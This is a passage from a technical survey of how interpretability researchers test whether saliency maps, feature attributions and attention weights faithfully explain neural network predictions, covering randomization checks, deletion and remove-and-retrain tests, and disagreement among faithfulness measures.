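An edge detector is a classical piece of image-processing software that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no model and no training data, so it would fail both tests completely. Yet when Adebayo and colleagues set its output beside saliency maps for the same photographs, the pictures were strikingly similar. The methods whose maps resembled it most, guided backpropagation and its variants, were also the ones that responded least to randomization. (Researchers compared attributions with an edge filter again in 2026.)

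In the terms used above, the edge map is plausible but not faithful. It looks like a good explanation because people expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's outline, and a viewer who already thinks the network recognises birds by their shape will take the map as confirmation.

Even a network with random weights can produce such a map. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one small filter over the picture, passes each result through a ReLU unit, and adds up the outputs. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units, meaning units with a positive input. In an area of uniform brightness, either all the units are active or none are, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some units switch on or off, so the gradient changes.

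Take an invented row of pixels with brightness 1 on the left and 5 on the right, and a filter that adds a pixel to its left neighbour and subtracts its right neighbour. In the dark area the filter gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, and in the bright area it gives $5 + 5 - 5 = 5$, so the units there are active. At the last dark pixel it gives $1 + 1 - 5 = -3$, so that unit is inactive. The gradients along the row are

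$$\ldots\; 1,\; 1,\; 0,\; 0,\; 2,\; 1,\; 1\; \ldots$$

with the last dark pixel getting the second 0 and the first bright pixel getting the 2. The only visible feature of this saliency map is the edge. Nobody trained the filter to find edges, and many other arbitrary filters would show it too.

Gradient times input has a simpler problem. Even if the gradient is pure noise, multiplying it by the picture gives a noisy version of the picture. Black pixels have a value of zero, so the map for a white digit on a black background has the digit's shape whatever the network does. A viewer could easily mistake it for a legitimate explanation.

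### The sign and the input multiplier

Sundararajan and Taly objected, in a reply to an early version of the work, that integrated gradients appears to fail only because the comparison ignores the signs of the scores. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) accept this point in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A score of +3 means that a pixel counts for the class and −3 means that it counts against it, so a comparison that treats them as equal discards much of the explanation.

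The objection is right about the method, but it does not help a person looking at a map that shows only the size of each score, not its sign. Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that users may well judge explanations by eye, in which case doing well on some measure isn't enough. Someone who uses integrated gradients on images should at least draw positive and negative scores in different colours.

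Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the surviving outline to the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by this factor, which depends on the input and the baseline but not on the weights. When the researchers left the factor out, the maps for Inception looked random from the third layer of randomization onwards, and the SSIM was roughly halved.

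Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the test on text, using BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained further to classify the sentiment of sentences. Integrated gradients changed when the model was randomized, with or without the factor, and the typical similarity to the original explanation was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the attributions across the list to get one score per word. Positive and negative contributions cancelled in the sum, and the list has no visible structure like the outline of a bird. The similarity results are averages over only ten inputs, but they are still a good reason to repeat the test before applying conclusions about saliency maps to highlighted words. The researchers recommend comparing maps with and without the factor, which takes almost no extra work.

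### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a more fundamental objection. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct explanation of a trained network should highlight the digit. The explanation of a random network may highlight it too, because even untrained networks respond to the structure of an image. The two maps will then be similar even if the method is sound. ImageNet photographs, which often have a single object in the middle, may have the same problem.

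They treat the task as a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison. It determines both what the trained model learns and which images go into the test. To measure the effect of the model on the map $S$, they average over tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(t \mid x),$$

where $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is an untrained one. The original experiments used only ordinary tasks, in which the difference in brackets may be small for every reasonable method.

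Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where the right explanation should look different from the whole object. In one, they deleted the bottom half of each digit in a random 50% of MNIST and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete. For a complete digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. In another, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the class. They trained a network to about 77% accuracy on such pairs. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients highlighted the espresso for the trained network, but both halves of the picture for the untrained one.

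So guided backpropagation does depend on what the model has learned, at least sometimes, and the claim that it doesn't was too strong. The evidence consists of example maps on tasks built for the test, but a few clear examples are enough to refute a claim of independence.

I don't think this helps the doctor with the X-ray. Her map looked the same with a random network, and a method's success on espressos and baboons does not make that map informative. Chaszczewicz's view seems right to me that a failed test shows only that this combination of method, model and task produces explanation-like pictures without training, not that the method generally ignores the weights. But a user has one particular combination and needs to know if it fails. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reaches a similar practical conclusion for networks that locate objects in pictures.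 The explanations from a variant of guided backpropagation changed by different amounts on different detectors, and the variant failed on one of them, so the paper recommends testing every pairing of model and method.

### Noise gets the best score

A natural use of the test is to rank methods, preferring the one whose maps change most. Binder and colleagues argue that this rewards noise. For a patch from two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM is the product of two factors. The first compares the average scores in the patch, and the second compares the patterns:

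$$\frac{C + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{C + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)},$$

where the variances and the covariance are taken over the pixels of the patch and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose that both variances are 0.04 and $C$ is 0.0009. With a covariance of 0.03, the second factor is about 0.75. With a covariance of zero, it is about 0.01. Two maps of independent random noise have an expected covariance of zero, so a "method" that ignores the model and draws random pixels gets an almost perfect score.

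Real explanation methods produce noisy maps too. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so erratically from one input to the next that they resemble noise, and so does gradient times input. A noisy map differs from almost any other map, including the randomized network's, so the similarity score can't distinguish the effect of noise from the effect of losing the trained weights.

Binder and colleagues compared the randomization test's rankings with those from an occlusion test, which hides the regions with the highest scores in a map and measures how far the network's output falls. They blurred 30 regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, for three networks. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation did worse than all three in the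 randomization test. Occlusion is also imperfect, because a blurred photograph is not a normal input. But the two tests' rankings differ so much that it is hard to keep believing that a map is more faithful if it changes more under randomization.

### What a randomized network still computes

Binder and colleagues also argue that cascading randomization destroys less than it seems to. When only the top layers are random, the network is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ the random upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no $g$ can respond to it, so a faithful explanation must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. In VGG-16 with random upper layers, a lake and a patch of grass correctly stayed irrelevant. The maps from before and after randomization were therefore alike partly because the two networks shared their lower layers.

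Strong signals also tend to survive randomization. If one group of units feeding a randomized unit is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, then by a theorem in the paper, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive output. The most active parts of the lower layers therefore usually still stand out in the explanation.

Some networks also have skip connections, which add a copy of a layer's input to its output. Randomizing the layer doesn't affect this copy. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes before and after randomizing one layer were clearly correlated, and the explanation barely changed. This is how an explanation should behave when randomization largely preserves the network's output.

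This weakens the section's opening inference. An unchanged explanation is strong evidence against a method only if the network's behaviour has changed completely. Someone who runs the test should therefore check the network's outputs as well as the maps, and should not draw conclusions from the first few steps of a cascade. A map that stays the same when every weight is random still counts against the method, although the network's design can preserve some structure even then.

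Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to choose between two methods that both respond to it. They also suggest randomizing from the bottom up, which removes the strong signals at their source.

### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their first version randomizes from the bottom up and reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the input before comparing. Averaging made gradient-based methods look worse, as one would expect if noise had been improving their scores. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains some of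 the gap but far from all of it.

Their second version does not compare the maps pixel by pixel at all. It randomizes the whole network and asks whether the explanation has become more complex:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b .$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network, and $p_b$ is the share of pixels whose score falls into bin $b$ of a histogram. If three quarters of the original scores fall into one bin and the rest into another, $\xi$ is 0.56. If the scores spread evenly over four bins after randomization, $\xi$ rises to 1.39, and $q$ is about 1.5. The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful explanation of it should carry less information.

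The rankings changed a lot. Guided backpropagation now ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random attributions scored lower than under the original test, which is an improvement, but they did not always rank last.

This version can miss changes in an explanation because a histogram does not record where the pixels are. If randomization moved every highlight from the wolf to the snow, $q$ would be zero even though the explanation had changed completely. So a low value of $q$ is poor evidence that a method's explanations don't depend on the model.

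Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' own scores stay stable under small disturbances and react to large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the complexity version scored between 0.55 and 0.74 across the settings, and the original between 0.52 and 0.69. The revised tests were usually more reliable, but often not by a statistically clear margin. Every attribution method they examined responded to randomization to some degree, including the ones that failed in 2018.

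People still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomization to HiT, a transformer for classifying images. Randomizing the classification layer brought the correlation between the old and new maps below 0.5, and the correlation levelled off as more layers were randomized. The paper presents this as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result suggests that the maps depend on the learned weights, which is a weaker claim.

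### Passing without being faithful

A faithful explanation has to depend on the model, so we can rule out a method whose output never changes with the weights. But changing with the weights does not make an explanation faithful, as the two-word classifier from the beginning shows. It gave "belief" a weight of 0.5 and "Posting" a weight of 3. Suppose randomization changes these weights to −1 and 0.2. For the same message, the gradients become −1 and 0.2, gradient times input gives −10 and 0.2, and the SHAP values are −2 and 0.16. All the numbers change, so all three methods pass. Yet for the original classifier they did not all rank the same word higher, and the test cannot show which comparison the user needs.

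Even a useless method can pass this test. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Nothing it highlights influences the prediction, but it would pass easily because a randomized model is wrong far more often, which would shift the highlights from words to punctuation.

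## Removing the features an explanation calls important

Deleting the words that Jacovi and Goldberg's heat map highlights would not change the prediction, which would show that the heat map is unfaithful. Deletion tests apply this idea to real attributions, as Binder and colleagues did with their occlusion test. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to choose what to erase when they removed the photographer's tag. In a deletion test, the attribution determines what to erase, so a program can test thousands of inputs.

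### Deleting features in order

The usual test takes a classifier, an input and an attribution, and goes as follows:

1. Rank the parts of the input by their attribution.
2. Record the model's score $f(x)$ for the class it predicts.
3. Remove the top-ranked part and record the score for the same class again. In a text this means deleting a word, and in an image it means covering some pixels with grey, a blur or random values.
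4. Remove the next part as well, and continue for $L$ steps.
5. Average the drops in the score.

Samek and colleagues introduced a common version in 2017 and named it the area over the perturbation curve. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ top-ranked parts and $x^{\setminus S_k}$ is the input without them, it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S_k})\big].$$

Suppose removing two words, one at a time, lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3. The average drop is $(0 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3$. Removing the same words in the opposite order might give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for an average drop of 0.23. The first ranking does better because it puts the more influential word first.

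An insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the top-ranked pixels first. If the ranking is good, the score should recover quickly.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Some explanations don't score every word but pick out a few as the reason for the prediction. Such a subset of the input is called a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for rationales in 2020, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write as

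$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^{R}),$$

where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without the rationale $R$, and $x^{R}$ is the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the real reason ought to hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, which is confusing given its name, because the rationale alone ought to give nearly the same score as the whole input.

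Take an invented two-class example in which the full input scores 0.95, and compare two one-word rationales, *a* and *c*.

| Rationale | Score of the word alone | Score without the word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| *c* | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The word *a* is the better rationale by sufficiency, and *c* is the better one by comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. The word *a* alone is nearly enough to produce the prediction, but so are the other words without it. The word *c* alone does not support the prediction, but removing it weakens the prediction more than removing *a* does. The word "not" might behave this way in a review that calls a film "not bad".

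For attributions, Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity in 2019. One changes the input by some random amount $I$, uses the attribution $\phi$ to predict how far the score will fall, and squares the error:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

If the changes are deletions of whole words, $\phi^\top I$ is just the sum of the deleted words' scores. Suppose the tester deletes either *a* or *c*, with equal probability. An attribution of 0.05 to *a* and 0.09 to *c* predicts both drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. Another attribution might score each word by how much it alone raises the probability above 0.5, which gives 0.35 for *a* and 0 for *c*. Its infidelity is $(0.30^2 + 0.09^2)/2 \approx 0.05$. The result depends on which changes the tester chooses, and testing with single deletions favours an attribution computed from single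 deletions.

### Damage from the removal itself

The main fault of these tests is that removing parts of an input makes it unlike the data the model was trained on. A photograph covered in grey squares may get a low score because the evidence is gone or because the model behaves erratically on such images, and the drop in score is not enough to distinguish the two. This problem probably affects sufficiency more than comprehensiveness, since a single word is a much stranger input than a sentence with one word missing.

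Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet test picture with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design on pictures altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

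Removing almost anything from the input lowers the original network's accuracy, so a deletion test on that network can make any attribution look good. One remedy is to edit the input in ways that keep it natural. Hooker and colleagues instead retrained the model.

### Remove and retrain

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", computes an attribution for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the attribution found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. Because the new network was trained on images altered in the same way, a drop in accuracy should not be due to the altered images being unfamiliar.

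Hooker and colleagues compared the attributions with two rankings that don't depend on the model, one random and one from an edge filter. These are the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed, averaged over five networks.

| Ranking used to remove pixels | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.41% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
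| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |

After retraining, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than choosing pixels at random, although they had appeared to work on the original network. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, but two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Here, both variants used gradients from 15 noisy copies of each picture. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

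The simple methods did worse than random partly because of the sign of their scores, which also caused problems in the randomization tests. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so when 90% of the pixels have been removed, those left have the most negative scores, and these may matter a great deal to the network. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, which ignores the sign, all three methods did slightly better than random. That is still a poor result for methods that people use to decide whether to trust a model, though it is not as bad as the results in the table.

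They also tried the opposite procedure, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. It hardly distinguished between the methods.

### A different model

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. A more basic drawback is that ROAR measures the accuracy of these new networks, while the attributions explain the original one.

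This matters even in their own demonstration of why retraining is necessary. They fitted a linear model to artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the class. They then removed features in order of what they considered the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the four informative features.

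Hooker and colleagues concluded that the test without retraining gives the wrong answer. But all 16 features shared a common source of noise, and a linear model can use uninformative features to cancel noise in the informative ones. In a smaller, invented example, let the signal be $s$ and the noise $n$, and let the features be $x_1 = s + n$, $x_2 = n$ and $x_3 = n$. The model $f = x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3$ recovers $s$ exactly. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes its output to $s + \tfrac12 n$, which is worse, so this model uses $x_2$. A model retrained without $x_2$ can compute $x_1 - x_3 = s$ and lose nothing, so $x_2$ is unimportant according to ROAR.

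ROAR therefore measures which features hold information about the class that the remaining features lack, but someone deciding whether to deploy a model wants to know which features that model uses. The difference is greatest for spurious cues. After removing the photographer's tag from the horse pictures and retraining, one might find that accuracy barely changed, because the classifier could learn from the hurdles or the horse instead. An attribution that had correctly identified the tag would then score poorly. Something similar happened with the newsgroup classifier, which relied on the names of frequent posters after Ribeiro and colleagues removed the headers.

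Redundancy within the input has the same effect. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, consider two examples that differ in two pixels, either of which is enough to tell them apart. Accuracy falls only when both pixels are removed, so an attribution that ranks the more distinctive pixel higher gets the same result as one that ranks it lower. Hooker and colleagues knew about this problem and removed pixels at several levels, from 10% to 90%, hoping that a sudden fall in accuracy would reveal a redundant group. This helps to find the group but doesn't show which of its pixels the original model relied on.

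### Grey silhouettes and blurry maps

Retraining also lets the network learn from the shape of the removed region. If the attribution highlights a whole bird, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a grey silhouette, and the new network can learn to recognise birds by their silhouettes. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a good attribution look bad.

In 2022, Rong and colleagues proposed a variant called ROAD ("remove and debias") to prevent this leak. As Park and colleagues describe it, ROAD fills each gap with a noisy interpolation instead of a fixed colour, so that a network can't easily detect where the gap was. The method works only for images, because it depends on neighbouring pixels being similar.

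Both procedures favour blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) first compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which involves a model. A network retrained on pictures with half their pixels removed reached 71.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28.2% when they formed one random rectangle. A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the contents of a large hole.

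They then took ordinary attribution maps and smoothed them without consulting the model. Smoothing a map can't add information about the model. Write $Z$ for the model and explanation method, $A$ for the map, $\tilde A$ for the smoothed map and $X$ for the input. Then

$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Even so, smoothing with a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Another way of coarsening the maps improved them in 74 and 76. Some of the improvements were small, and the results for GradCAM, whose maps are coarse to begin with, were inconclusive.

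A constructed example in the paper shows that the ROAR score can improve even if the attribution loses all connection to the model. Each input consists of two random bits, and the class is the first bit. Half of the models rely on the first bit and half on the second, and the attribution correctly points to the bit each model uses. After that bit is removed, the class can still be read from many of the altered inputs. If the attribution instead ignores the model and always points to the first bit, removing that bit makes the class unpredictable, which is the best possible ROAR result.

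This casts some doubt on the top methods in the table above. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Their large lead may partly reflect the shape of the removed regions, but nobody has rerun the comparison with regions of the same shape, so it is hard to say how much. At the least, a good ROAR score is weak evidence that a method is faithful if its maps are smoother than its rivals'.

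### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, describe a less compute-intensive way to prepare a model for missing pixels. They continue training the existing classifier for a while on ordinary images, half of which have one random patch blanked out. The patches don't depend on the class or on any attribution, so their positions carry no information about the class, and the same model can be used to test every attribution method.

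One method divides each test image into 16 patches, deletes each patch in turn, and records how far the classifier's score for the correct class falls. It also sums the attribution within each patch. The result for the image is the rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums.

Ranks also make it possible to compare different models, because they don't change when every drop is doubled. In an ordinary deletion test, a model whose scores are all twice as large shows drops twice as large, so it may seem better explained when it is only more confident.

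The extra training raised ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. On images missing the patch whose removal hurt accuracy most, accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%. The outputs of the old and new networks differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, a network of a different design. So the tested model differs from the original, but much less than one trained from scratch on altered images would.

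On ResNet-50, the best general-purpose method, a version of integrated gradients, had an average correlation of only 0.25. BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable that classifies an image by combining evidence from small regions, reached 0.797 with its built-in explanation. The correlation also fell as ResNets got deeper, and it was lower for a vision transformer than for ResNet-50. The more accurate models in the study generally had lower correlations. These results suggest that the quality of an explanation depends at least as much on the model as on the method, so a method's success on one classifier is weak evidence that it will work on another.

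BagNet's advantage may be partly due to deleting patches one at a time. When a patch is deleted, a network that adds up local evidence loses roughly the same amount whatever else is in the picture. In a network that combines distant parts, two patches might each be enough for the prediction, so deleting either one would change nothing. An attribution that correctly credited both would then score lower. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only single patches, and argue that any explanation simpler than the model has to approximate somewhere. Their test also doesn't show which pixels matter within a patch. With 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too low to tell them apart.

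Their results contradict ROAR on whether to ignore the sign of an attribution. Doing so improved the simple methods under ROAR but made the better methods worse here. Hesse and colleagues traced a similar conflict to how much of the image the tester removes. In an ordinary deletion test, which eventually removes nearly the whole image, ignoring the sign helped as long as they computed the attribution only once, for the intact image. When they recomputed it after every removal, the signed versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input performed best. The sign seems to be informative about small changes to an input but misleading about large ones.

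### When the measures disagree

Someone who wants to pick an explanation method by its test results will soon find tests that favour different methods. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, cite an earlier benchmark whose measures partly contradicted each other. They suggest borrowing a check from psychological testing, in which one treats each image as a judge who ranks the explanation methods and computes how far the judges agree:

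$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If $\alpha$ is near zero, the measure ranks the methods almost at random from one image to the next, and its average is no guide to the next image. A high $\alpha$ is necessary but far from sufficient. A "measure" that always ranked the methods alphabetically would score a perfect 1.

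Consistent measures can still contradict each other, as the example of *a* and *c* showed for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Using a single model and input, Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also conflict with both. Their input has four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions, each with its two top-scored features as the rationale.

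| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution is the best by one measure. Deleting feature 3 alone loses 2 points and deleting feature 4 alone loses 1, so these features are the least important by single deletions. But deleting both loses 19 of the 20 points, because each can largely substitute for the other. An attribution that exactly predicts the effect of deleting each feature alone doesn't capture this joint effect.

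Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because an explanation has no definite meaning on its own. Highlighting a few words could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. A list of scores could predict what happens when each feature changes, or only rank the features. One can check an explanation's accuracy only after settling what it is supposed to mean, and that depends on its intended use. No single measure of faithfulness is therefore best, and whoever reports one should also state the purpose and why the measure suits it.

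In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these with a version of SHAP that divides the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

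Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. The law's purposes, which include helping applicants improve or correct their records, count against the SHAP ranking in the first case, but they don't provide a replacement that works in both.

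Comprehensiveness is more relevant than sufficiency when checking a classifier for a spurious cue. The concern is that predictions will go wrong where the cue is absent, and comprehensiveness comes closer to measuring whether a prediction depends on the cue. If *c* in the earlier example were a header word, it would score poorly on sufficiency, although removing it does more harm than removing *a*. But if the header contained two such words that could substitute for each other, one would have to remove both to see the dependence.

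Shanklin and colleagues are persuasive about the conflicts in their table, where the measures are exact and the purposes differ. Other conflicts come from measurement error. For example, when a network fails because it has never seen a picture full of grey squares, stating one's purpose does not make the result more informative.

### Intervening on a language model's internal features

Researchers can also run deletion tests on the quantities a model computes internally. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each number, called a feature, stands for something recognisable. They can set a feature to zero or increase it, run the rest of the language model, and see how the output changes.

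Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used such interventions to test attributions on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, with an autoencoder of 32,768 features. They trained two probes, which are small classifiers that read the features and predict whether a film review is positive. The linear probe was 76.1% accurate, and the other, a small neural network, was 73.5% accurate. They used SHAP and other methods to attribute the probes' outputs to features, averaging over many reviews. Then they increased each of 116 features at the last word of the text and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

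The table gives the rank correlations between attributions and measured shifts. "Size" ignores the signs and "direction" includes them.

| Probe | Attribution | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | **0.26** | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | **0.41** |
| Neural network | SHAP | **0.28** | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | **0.28** | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

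Only the correlations in bold remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For the neural network probe, the attributions from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than any of them correlated with the effects of the interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they are faithful.

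That conclusion seems right, but the low correlations are not entirely due to SHAP. The attributions explain the probe's output, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2's next-word prediction. SHAP is exact for a linear probe, so a low correlation there can mean that the probe uses features that hardly affect GPT-2's prediction.

The correlation for direction is near zero because a linear probe's SHAP values, like the two-word classifier's, measure each feature against its average. Averaged over many reviews of the same kind as the background, these values are close to zero, and their signs are largely due to chance. The probe's own weights keep their signs, which would explain why they did so much better on direction.

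Attributions for individual reviews avoid this averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them with the averaged ones on 100 reviews, this time setting features to zero. Among the features active in a review, the individual SHAP values correlated only weakly with the direction of the effect, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, but they did better than the averaged values, which correlated at −0.31 and −0.44. The individual values were no better on the size of the effect, and for the neural network the averaged values were clearly better, at 0.37 against 0.08.

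Finally, they made pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit, and checked whether SHAP ranked the features that had changed above features chosen at random. Chance would give 50%. SHAP ranked the changed features higher 79% of the time when the edit added a clause expressing a sentiment, but only 52% of the time when it deleted the only sentiment word. GPT-2's preference between the two test words moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so deleting the word usually did affect the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word shifts many features slightly, each by too little to detect. Because other features may carry the same information, removing one feature and seeing no effect is poor evidence that the model doesn't use that information.

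## Different explanations for the same prediction

The randomization tests change the model and check whether the explanation changes too. One can also keep the prediction fixed and check whether the explanation changes. If it does, sometimes at least one of the two explanations is wrong, but both can be correct. For example, gradients and gradient times input ranked the two-word classifier's words differently, and both rankings were correct. How to interpret a disagreement depends on whether it came from the attention weights, the input, the attribution method or the model.

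### Swapping the attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, in this case in both directions. The network gives each word $t$ a hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers that reflects the word and its context. An attention layer then assigns the weights $\alpha_t$, and the output is

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big),$$

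where $\theta$ holds learned weights and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. People often take a large $\alpha_t$ to mean that word $t$ was responsible for the prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if this were so, moving the weight to other words should change the output.

They first shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times, leaving the hidden states unchanged. The output often hardly changed, even when one word had held much of the weight. Then, for each text, they searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that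 maximum.

In one negative film review, the original attention weights emphasised "waste", and the alternative weights emphasised "was". With either set of weights, the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

There were exceptions, such as in hospital records, where a few words reliably identify patients with diabetes and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace also conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights itself.

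### Weights that a whole model has learned

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made that concession their main objection in *Attention is not not Explanation*. The attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, and it learns to do so along with the rest of the network. Weights inserted by hand, separately for each review, don't belong to any trained model. The average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings produce the same number.

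Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on the same kind of network. In the first, they forced all the attention weights to be equal. This lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. If a network does as well with equal weights, finding that shuffled weights barely change its predictions is poor evidence about attention in general, so they dropped the two news datasets.

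Next, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting points, to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. It varied a lot on diabetes records without the diagnosis, which makes the alternative weights found there less impressive.

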